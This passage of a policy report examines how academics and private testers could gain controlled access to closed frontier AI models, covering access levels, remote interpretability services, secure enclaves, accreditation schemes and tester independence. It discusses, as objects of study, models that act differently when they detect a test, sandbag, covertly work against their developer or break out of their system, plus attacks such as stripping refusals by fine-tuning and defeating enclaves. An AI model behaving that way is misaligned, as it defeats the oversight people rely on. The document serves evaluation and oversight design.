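| AL3 | read and change activations; compute gradients; fine-tune towards any goal the tester defines | detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

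Evaluators get at least 20 business days of testing at the first two levels and more at the third. Charnock and colleagues thought the second level, AL2, was "clearly within reach" for companies. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The levels suit safety testers better than they suit academics who work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Someone who only wants to read activations has to ask for AL3, although AL2 already lets a tester fine-tune the refusals away, which is more dangerous than reading activations. An admission body would do better to grant specific operations, such as reading activations without fine-tuning, than a level.

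Even AL3 isn't enough to answer every scientific question about a model. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models and for many interpretability questions. Finding out how training produced a behaviour often also requires the training data, gradients or versions of the model saved during training.

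### An interface to the internals

Academics can already run experiments inside large open-weight models that they couldn't afford to host. A team at Northeastern University runs a free service for this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with money from the US National Science Foundation and on computers at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights.

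Few universities can run a model of that size, which limits what they study. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

An experiment on NDIF works like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, marking where to read or change the model's internal values. In one example, the code sets three neurons in a small Llama model to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the".
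2. A program called NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, without running it.
3. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF's servers, which insert the operations into the model's own computation.
4. The servers send back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. In the example, the model now continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

Many people can share one copy of the model this way, because their changes don't persist. For models with 3 billion weights or more, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that working this way was faster than loading the model onto the researcher's own machine.

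NDIF offers no closed models, but its developers say that companies could adopt the design. A graph is built from a known set of operations, so a company could check it automatically and reject any graph that would save the weights. Arbitrary code, which Anthropic let its own researchers run through its internal tool Garçon, is much harder to check. A version for closed models would need stricter rules than NDIF has, since NDIF has little reason to guard weights that anyone can download.

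Blocking direct copying wouldn't stop every leak. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to score every possible next token. Companies treat *h*, the model's internal width, as a trade secret. But a tester can find it by collecting many sets of scores and counting the independent directions among them, since there are at most *h*. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might let a tester recover parts of the model, or even the weights.

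Limiting how much data an account can export makes stealing a full model impractical. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a day, copying the weights directly would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. But the limit also constrains legitimate research. If one layer's activations for each token are 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, the daily allowance covers only about 3,000 tokens. Researchers would have to do their analysis on the server and export only their conclusions, which is also safer.

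### Code that staff run, and supervised rooms

A company that doesn't want outside researchers connected to its systems can have its own staff run their experiments. The researcher gets a fake model or dataset in the same format as the real one, writes code that works on it, and submits the code. Staff read the code, run it on the real model or dataset, and return the result.

This suits a well-defined question, such as how often a topic appears in the training data. It works poorly for exploratory research, because in interpretability one result usually determines the next experiment. If each review takes a working day, a sequence of 50 small experiments takes ten weeks. The company also sees the whole study before anyone else.

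In a supervised room, the researcher can explore the model freely at a terminal with no outside connection. Besides escorts and screening, Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices, and permissions limited to what the job needs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only some of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to show anyone.

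A secure room protects the weights well, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of data, but it is much less effective at protecting a training technique that can be described in a sentence. It is also expensive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) observes that studies of companies' systems have typically needed long legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions asked, and that none of these scales easily.

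### Why privacy has to run both ways

All these arrangements protect the company from the researcher. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need protection from the company, and that most proposals leave this out.

They define the problem with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator requires. Let *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

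*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

Activations are a typical item in the first overlap. The second arises because a company wants assurance that the tester is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way to get it is to watch everything the tester types, including test questions the company has no direct need to read.

A company that has seen the questions might train on them by accident, or deliberately tune the model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other signals to detect an official emissions test, and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test. It helps if the company promises not to log the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that it keeps the promise.

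Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that the tests can't be scrutinised, so a bad evaluator might go unnoticed. They suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators instead. The second is that companies know their models best and could improve the tests if they saw them, a point Anthropic made after an early audit by the group that became METR. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give the evaluator more information about the model, and that independence may be worth some wasted effort.

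The argument is strongest for reusable tests and for government tests built on secrets. It is weaker for a professor who will publish the method anyway, though even a professor might not want the company to read a critical study before it is finished and perhaps adjust the model.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to look into. It can hide the weights from the tester and the test from the company at the same time. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how:

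1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software that has been loaded and signs it. This is called attestation.
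4. The company and the tester each compare the fingerprint with that of software they have inspected. If it matches, one sends in the weights and the other the test, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key.

Each side's code may itself be secret. The proposed solution lets either side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

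The first trial with an AI company was tiny. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, using its own software, PySyft, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret tests. They report how long the trial took but not how much it cost. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

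In August 2026, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on a single H100. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unused questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side was protecting anything really secret.

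In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it and agreed to go ahead anyway. The test also ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are usually considered secure because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break one, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. The arrangement was a real improvement on a promise not to log prompts, but AVERI still had to trust Google.

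It was also a question-and-answer test. No published trial has let an outsider study the internals of a closed frontier model in an enclave.

Speed is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with and without the protection, using eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Well-configured models lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering prompts, and training lost 10–13%. Badly configured ones lost 30–40%. (Both work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests an interest in the answer, but their method is careful.)

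Interpretability work may well be nearer the high end of the range of slowdowns. Every instruction sent to a protected chip carries an extra delay. In a synthetic test, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the computer sent each operation separately, but only 4% longer when it bundled them. An experiment that keeps interrupting the model to read or change its values could lose much of the benefit of bundling. A slower run would still be acceptable for most academic studies.

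Scale and hardware security are more serious problems. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other chips. The next generation encrypts both, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine and didn't examine whether the protection holds. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat current enclaves and Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope.

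So an enclave protects weights well against a researcher who logs in from a university and never goes near the machine, but poorly against whoever owns the building. A company worried about academic users could reasonably put its weights in an enclave on a government cluster. A company that distrusted the government itself would gain much less from doing so.

### Checking what leaves

No matter how well the machine hides the weights, the researcher eventually takes some results away. Government statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025), from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a pilot in which researchers could request only summaries such as counts and averages. The system combined figures from two sites in an enclave, added random noise and hid any result below 5.

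The pilot set the noise parameter, ε, to 1. For a simple count, adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most *e*, about 2.7. The noise exceeds 3 in either direction only about 5% of the time (*e*⁻³), so it barely affects a count of 2,000 but blurs a count of 6. If the system drew fresh noise each time, however, someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the typical error from 1.4 to 0.14. A system therefore also has to limit the total number of questions.

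These methods work well for some results of AI research, such as an average score over a thousand prompts, which reveals little about any one secret prompt. The methods are useless for a jailbreak, because the dangerous result may be one sentence and adding noise would only spoil it. A person who understands the hazard has to read such results before they leave the cluster. Free text in general needs the same review, because a short explanation can contain a trade secret that no limit on file size would catch.

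### One study, stage by stage

A university team might want to know whether a closed model behaves well because it recognises it is being tested. Anthropic and UK AISI investigated Mythos 5 but left that question open for newer models.

The team would first develop its methods on an open-weight model through NDIF, which it can do without anyone's permission. It would then need AL1 access to the closed model to test it on pairs of hacking scenarios that differ only in how real they look. The model might, for example, attack an outside system in 40% of the realistic scenarios and 5% of the obviously artificial ones.

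Next, the team looks for an internal signal that distinguishes the two kinds of scenario. This requires activations, but they needn't leave the company, because the team can train a classifier on the server and take away only its accuracy at each layer.

A classifier can find a signal that the model never uses, so the team also has to test whether the signal affects behaviour. The standard method is activation patching: run the model on an artificial scenario, replace some of its activations with those from the matching realistic one, and see what it does. An interface like NDIF's can do the swap and return just the new attack rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 26%, the swapped activations account for

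(26 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 60%

of the gap. The team should also swap unrelated activations of similar size, in case any disturbance makes the model more aggressive.

If UK AISI then offered its unpublished scenarios as a stronger check, an enclave could keep them from the company, but only if the Gemini trial's method were extended to cover activations. Classified scenarios would have to run on a government machine. Tracing the signal to its origin in training would require searching the training data, which the company's staff could do, and repeating the patching experiment on versions of the model saved during training. Before publication, someone would check any example prompts that reliably provoke an attack, but the percentages could be published without this check.

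The team would not need to hold the weights at any stage. A copy would be more useful for work that an interface's designers did not anticipate, such as inventing a new way to modify a model, or measuring in detail how the chips behave, which Nvidia's enclaves are designed to prevent. A copy would also help with replication, because companies retire models, and another team that wanted to repeat the patching experiment three years later might no longer have access to the model. A government cluster could solve that problem by keeping the retired model and letting later researchers use it through the same interface.

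## By what criteria should academic researchers be authorised?

An interface that keeps the weights on a server makes it safer to admit academics, but each of them still takes up staff time and adds some risk. They should therefore be authorised only if they bring something that government testers lack.

Academic researchers most clearly contribute new methods. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published a widely used method for computing attack prompts from gradients. University laboratories also developed TEE.fail, the attack that defeated current secure enclaves. Government staff who have to test a new model every few weeks have little time to invent techniques. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of getting evaluations built. It lists replication and room for experiment among the advantages of paying outsiders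 to build them, and weaker quality control and less public accountability among the likely disadvantages.

Academics also publish their methods, so other laboratories can find mistakes in them, which hardly anyone can do for a classified benchmark. Officials who can tell CAISI to stop issuing reports have no such authority over a university, although they can make silence a condition of access.

Universities usually have no frontier model to sell. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private testers may depend on repeat business from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A tenured professor's salary does not depend on what an evaluation finds.

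An open-weight model is good enough for most academic questions. Someone who studies how refusals work in general, for example, loses little by using one. Researchers need a closed model only to study faults specific to it or abilities that no open model has yet.

Universities are also hard to secure. Thousands of students and visitors connect personal laptops to their networks, and many laboratory members leave every few years. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company sent them to approved outside researchers.

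Although universities have no AI products to sell, many professors advise AI companies, work for one part-time, or accept grants and free computing from one, and their students often leave for company jobs. Admitting many academic groups may also be impractical. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough staff with the experience to set up safe outside access, and fifty university groups would need far more of that help than one government institute.

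These objections rule out a general right of access for academics, but they are much weaker against admitting a team that has a question about one particular closed model and doesn't want to hold its weights.

### What academics can use now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved researchers free API credits, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. Credits make black-box research cheaper, but they mostly pay for access to models that any customer can use, and the company chooses which projects to support.

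UK AISI's Alignment Project funds outside research on how to keep advanced AI under control. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project, along with computing power. The grants don't oblige any company to give researchers access to its model.

Governments also give academics access to computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, in 2025. These resources are useful for work on open-weight models, but more chips wouldn't help with closed models because researchers lack permission to study them.

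The closest thing academics have to a legal right of access is in EU law. The EU's AI Office can appoint an academic as one of its experts, but the Office then decides what question to investigate. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, academics can propose their own questions and ask a regulator to make a large platform hand over data. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services covered (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It counts as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for AI. A researcher might use this route to get records of how OpenAI moderates conversations. However, the Act provides for access to "data", and reading that as permission to run experiments on the model's weights would be a considerable stretch.

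### Four systems that already authorise outsiders

Britain lets researchers study government records under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The system follows the "Five Safes", which the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* sets out:

- Safe people: researchers have training and accreditation.
- Safe projects: a panel has approved the study as lawful, ethical and in the public interest.
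- Safe settings: the work happens in an accredited secure computing environment.
- Safe data: staff remove identities before researchers see the records.
- Safe outputs: staff check everything that researchers want to take away.

The UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2021) asked for a degree with a good deal of maths or statistics, or three years of quantitative research, plus a course in handling data safely. A revision would cut the three years to two and widen the range of relevant degrees. The Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, also proposes letting researchers log in only from inside the United Kingdom. Accreditation lasts five years, but every project needs its own approval.

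This system is quick. In its first five years the panel accredited more than 6,200 researchers and 1,300 projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*. The average project review fell from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 in 2025. The panel cut this time mainly by letting its staff approve simple, low-risk projects, which make up 55% of the total and take well under a day. More complex projects still go to panel members and take about three days. Accrediting a person takes another three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, a Scottish guide for data users.

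Health service records fall outside the scheme, and researchers can wait far longer for them. *The Road to Hell Winds on* describes a team that filed 39 documents and waited two and a half years for linked health data. To use the same dataset for a second study, the team had to start again. This time the first approvals took nearly two years, and the data took another 18 months to arrive.

The United States has a stricter system for confidential census, tax and business records. Academics use them in federal statistical research data centers, secure rooms that the Census Bureau runs with universities. A researcher needs Special Sworn Status, which makes an outsider a temporary member of the bureau's staff under secrecy law. Applicants give fingerprints, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. For census data, the project must need non-public records and benefit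 the bureau's own work. Bureau staff check results before they leave the center. Approving the researcher and the project commonly takes months.

The American government authorises both laboratories and individual scientists to work with dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax and Ebola. The laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department, accepts inspections and names an official responsible for compliance. Each scientist undergoes an FBI security risk assessment, which checks for legal bars, including serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and links to terrorism. The scientist's approval expires after three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs that they are not.

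Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, can apply to become "vetted researchers". They must prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose its funding. They must also explain why they need the data, show that they can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives the regulator in the platform's home country 80 working days to answer. That country is usually Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

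| System | Who decides | Foreign researchers | Penalty for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| British accredited researchers | accreditation panel; the data's owner must also agree | no nationality rule, but proposed rules require them to be in the UK | up to two years in prison |
| US sworn status | Census Bureau and any other agency that owns the data | normally need three years' US residence in the last five | up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
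| US pathogen checks | CDC or Agriculture Department, after the FBI's check | bars most citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism | up to ten years in prison for a barred person who has a listed agent |
| EU vetted researchers | regulator where the platform is based | can apply from outside the EU | loss of access, besides any penalty under data protection law |

The European system has given researchers hardly any access so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), but a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later, regulators still hadn't approved anyone, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist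 Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities asked for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and got their answer in February 2026, after about 80 working days. They had failed on five of seven grounds:

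- They hadn't proved their status as researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish authority doesn't use.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They hadn't justified the data and the time periods they wanted.
- They hadn't explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

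Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and their security plan met the standards that had been enough to win them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is in effect a legal case brought by a university, and that a researcher should involve the university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

### What carries over to AI models

The British and European systems differ in more than efficiency. In Britain the data's owner has already agreed, the records sit in one of twelve accredited environments, and most checks on people happen before anyone proposes a project. A European applicant has to prove everything at once, to a regulator who may then have to defend the decision against a reluctant company. The European system is also much newer, but its timetable is too slow for AI testing. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, whereas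 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about ten. A team that applied on launch day could get permission to study a model only after its developer had replaced it. Governments should therefore authorise people and facilities in advance, for a class of models, so that only the project needs a decision when a new model appears.

"Safe data" is harder to apply to models. British officials can make a dataset safer by removing names and still leave most of its value, but removing a model's dangerous abilities would often remove what the researcher came to study. The nearest equivalent is to give most projects the public version, with its safeguards, and a few projects a version with the safeguards removed. Unlike a dataset, a model may also break out of the system it runs on. After the incidents of July 2026, a safe setting has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out,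 which makes the pathogen laboratory a better guide than the data centre.

### Criteria for the project and the university

Reviewers should ask for competence, because a badly run experiment can give false assurance about a model that millions of people use. Formal qualifications are a poor measure of competence in a young field where some good researchers have no doctorate. It helps to accept research experience instead, as Britain does, but it would help more to have applicants reproduce a known result on an open-weight model, through the same interface that serves the closed one. Doctoral students could work under provisional authorisation, as they can in Britain, where a fully accredited colleague directs the work and takes responsibility for it.

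The team should also have a research question that requires the depth of access it requests. It should name the operations it wants to perform, report what it learned from an open-weight model, and explain what it couldn't learn with shallower access. Otherwise, every team will request full access. Researchers can't list every experiment in advance, so reviewers can approve a set of operations for a fixed period and leave the individual experiments to the team. The British panel already accredits whole programmes of research as well as single studies.

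Institutional security is a harder criterion, because a strict standard would favour rich universities. According to Bruns, Article 40 applicants have to meet ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Few university departments could meet it unaided, and fewer still could protect the weights of a frontier model from a hostile state. They wouldn't have to protect the weights if the model stayed on a government or company machine. Britain's twelve environments serve more than 6,200 researchers, so most of the expensive security is in twelve places. The university would still have to provide managed computers, a private room for sensitive work and someone to cancel researchers' logins on the day they leave.

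Teams from several universities must also settle who pays if one partner causes a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi found that partners may need contracts with each other on security standards and liability. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their proposed safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both, and a contract could similarly divide responsibilities among the partners in advance.

### Criteria for the people

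A background check can find a false identity, a record of fraud or an undisclosed employer, but it is much worse at predicting what someone with a clean record will do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Checks also intrude on people's private lives, so their depth should depend on the access being granted. A researcher who reads activations through an interface that never releases weights needs little more than proof of identity and employment. Checks should be roughly as thorough as the Census Bureau's for anyone using a model that has serious hacking ability and no safeguards.

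Nationality is the most contentious criterion. A foreign government can threaten a researcher's family at home, and some governments require their citizens to help their intelligence services. American export rules can also be an obstacle. But nationality is a crude measure of loyalty, and citizens of trusted countries also sell secrets. The sworn-status rule, which requires three years' residence, is a reasonable compromise because it gives investigators a history to check. It would exclude most foreign students in their first years, but they could use open-weight models in the meantime. A government that wants to exclude citizens of particular countries should publish the list, as the pathogen rules in effect do, so that students don't spend a year on applications that are bound to fail.

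Funding and conflicts of interest need two different rules. A professor who takes money from the company whose model is under study may produce results that favour it, but readers can allow for that if they know about the funding. If the money comes from a rival company, the danger is a leak, which disclosure does not prevent. The Article 40 test covers both cases with one declaration of independence from relevant commercial interests. Applied strictly to AI, that test would disqualify many of the people who know most about frontier models. A narrower rule would require everyone to disclose all company funding and would bar anyone with a current paid tie to a rival from seeing trade secrets. Doctoral students need some protection. A ban on joining another AI company for a year after the project might be fair for a student who has seen how a model was trained, but it would be harsh for one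 who has only looked at some activations.

### Publication and penalties

A paper needs checking before it appears, like anything else that leaves the cluster. The risk is that a reviewer will also remove whatever is embarrassing, or just never reply. Three rules would limit this:

1. The reviewer may remove only material on a short published list, such as working attacks, trade secrets and classified information.
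2. If the reviewer hasn't objected within 30 days, the team may publish. A company that needs to repair a flaw can have up to 90 days, a period that many security researchers already give software makers.
3. A public register records every removal and the reason for it, without the dangerous detail.

The British proposals include a version of the last rule, for the exceptional cases where researchers leave something out of their results. They also address how a journal can check a paper when its referees can't see the evidence, a problem that most discussions of AI access ignore. Anyone who wanted to examine the data before publication would need accreditation too. For AI models, that would mean keeping a few authorised referees who could rerun an experiment through the same interface.

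A 30-day limit on review can't apply to classified material, since officials won't release secrets just because a reviewer missed the deadline. An academic who works with classified test questions may therefore never be able to publish the results, and should know that before starting.

The first sanction should be suspending the researcher's account, which is quick and stops further harm. The Article 40 regulator can withdraw a researcher's access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The next steps should be a ban on future access, a claim against the university and, for deliberate theft, prosecution. Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime in the United States, but penalties like those for sworn researchers would require an act of Congress. Heavy penalties may also lead a student who sends the wrong file to hide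 the mistake for fear of prison, when the cluster's managers need to hear of it within the hour. The rules should therefore promise lenient treatment for honest errors that people report at once.

### Should academics need a security clearance?

One argument for requiring a security clearance is convenience. The government already has investigators, standards and a way of monitoring people after approval, so it wouldn't have to invent a new check for AI researchers. Companies might also be more willing to give cleared researchers access to their models.

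A better argument for clearances is that they would let academics criticise the secret tests themselves. NIST needed outside cryptographers to work out how it had come to trust the NSA on Dual_EC. If the NSA's benchmark for hacking ability has a comparable fault, an academic without a clearance will never see enough of the benchmark to notice.

Requiring a security clearance would exclude far more researchers than requiring a background check. With rare and limited exceptions, only citizens can get American clearances, and National Science Foundation surveys have found that more than half of US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas. If half the students in a field were ineligible and teams formed at random, only one in eight three-student teams would be fully eligible. Real teams don't form at random, and laboratories would adapt, probably by giving the interesting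 projects to citizens. Britain does not bar all foreign nationals, but its Security Check, the usual clearance for access to secret material, normally requires about five years' residence. A foreign student could easily finish a doctorate before qualifying.

Clearances also take months. In the United States, people who have handled classified material must submit related writing for official review, often for the rest of their lives. A researcher who accepted that condition would give up part of the freedom to publish that makes academics worth admitting.

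Most academic research on the clusters doesn't require a security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overestimating the need for clearances even in biology, where many evaluations measure how well a model explains a method or helps when an experiment fails. Studies of a model's internals need secret information even less often. Governments should require a clearance for access to classified questions and results, but not simply for working on a full model. They should also clear a small standing group of academics to examine the secret tests, and accept that everyone else will work without seeing them.

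### An application from three people

Suppose a professor, a postdoc and a doctoral student at an American university want to know whether a closed frontier model "sandbags", or deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The professor and the postdoc are American, and the student is a Chinese citizen who has lived in the United States for four years. The professor also advises a rival AI company for $60,000 a year.

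They trained an open-weight model to fail on purpose, and their classifier used its activations to catch 90% of the deliberate failures while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. They now ask for 18 months with the closed model. They want to read its activations, fine-tune it, test a version with its safeguards removed on hacking tasks, see the government's classified questions and keep a copy of the weights.

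The team is clearly competent. The open-weight trial counts as the practical test for the professor and the postdoc, and the student can work under the postdoc with provisional authorisation. The research question also requires deep access to the model, because researchers can't detect sandbagging from wrong answers alone. Fine-tuning is justified too, because a little training may bring back a hidden ability and so show whether the classifier was right. The team doesn't need hacking tasks at first, because a model can also sandbag on mathematics, where it is much safer to test the method.

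The university has no certified security, but the model will stay on a government cluster and the university can supply three managed laptops and a private room. All three people pass the background check, and the student meets the residence rule. Officials may still worry about pressure from the Chinese government. They would also have to arrange an export licence, or an order like the one of June 2026 could remove the student overnight. The professor's consultancy is a direct conflict of interest, because a competitor pays the professor, who could learn something about the model's design from its activations.

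If the reviewers had to answer yes or no, they would have to refuse. The consultancy alone would justify it, and so would the request for the weights. A tiered decision could look like this:

| Request | Decision | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Question the public version | yes, immediately | all three |
| Read activations on the server and export only summaries | yes, after checks and training | postdoc and student; professor after ending the consultancy |
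| Fine-tune a disposable copy on mathematics | yes, with safety filters on | the same people |
| Test a safeguards-removed version on hacking | reconsider after six months, in a sealed environment | postdoc; professor after ending the consultancy |
| See classified questions | no; cleared staff run the classifier and report what they can | nobody on the team |
| Keep the weights | no | nobody on the team |

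The filters matter in the third row because even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. The student could do nearly all the work for a thesis on mathematical sandbagging. If the background checks took four months, the team could spend that time designing its tests on the public version. Under a yes-or-no system, the team would be refused access and perhaps placed at the back of the queue.

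The tiered decision is also unfair. If the hacking study goes ahead, the student may watch two colleagues write the more exciting paper and be unable to ask them about it. The reviewers could reduce the harm by releasing the scores to the whole team and restricting only the model and the attack code. They could also decide the student's case individually after a year of supervised work, but they should tell the student at the start if that is unlikely.

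Six decisions also take more work than one. Britain's experience suggests that this is manageable if staff handle the low-risk requests and experts review only the difficult ones. However, reviewers would have to track all the access each team has been granted, because a team that gets activations in January, fine-tuning in March and an unrestricted model in July may end up with a combination that nobody would have approved in a single application.

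## Who decides which outside organisations get in, and who checks the decision?

No panel accredits private testing firms. They examine a closed model at its developer's invitation, and the developer has a large say in what they look at. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer and the government jointly choose the trusted partners that receive a powerful hacking model before its general release. There are no published criteria for trusted partners and few settled standards for testers.

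### How companies choose and pay private testers

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability.

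The extracts quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the terms vary between organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its job looks like ordinary contract work.

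Some of the terms protect the testers' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal without disclosing the information.

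In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Still, an employee with bad news is unlikely to contact an assessor that must involve OpenAI before they can discuss it.

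Testers are funded differently. Irregular is a venture-backed commercial firm whose customers are AI companies. METR is a non-profit that has relied mainly on donations. In 2025 its stated policy was to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. Donations make a tester less dependent on AI companies' money, but it still needs a company's permission to see a closed model.

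A simple calculation shows why repeat business is a problem. Suppose a firm audits one company every year, and after a mild report the company renews the contract nine times out of ten. The number of further contracts the firm can expect, *E*, satisfies

*E* = 0.9 × (1 + *E*)

so *E* is 9. Now suppose that one harsh report lowers the next chance of renewal to 60%, after which everything returns to normal. The firm can then expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6 further contracts, so a single harsh report costs it three years' fees. The percentages are invented, but the incentive is real whenever the company under test decides whom to hire next. Firms also have reputations to protect, and a tester that never finds anything may eventually lose its value even to the companies that pay it.

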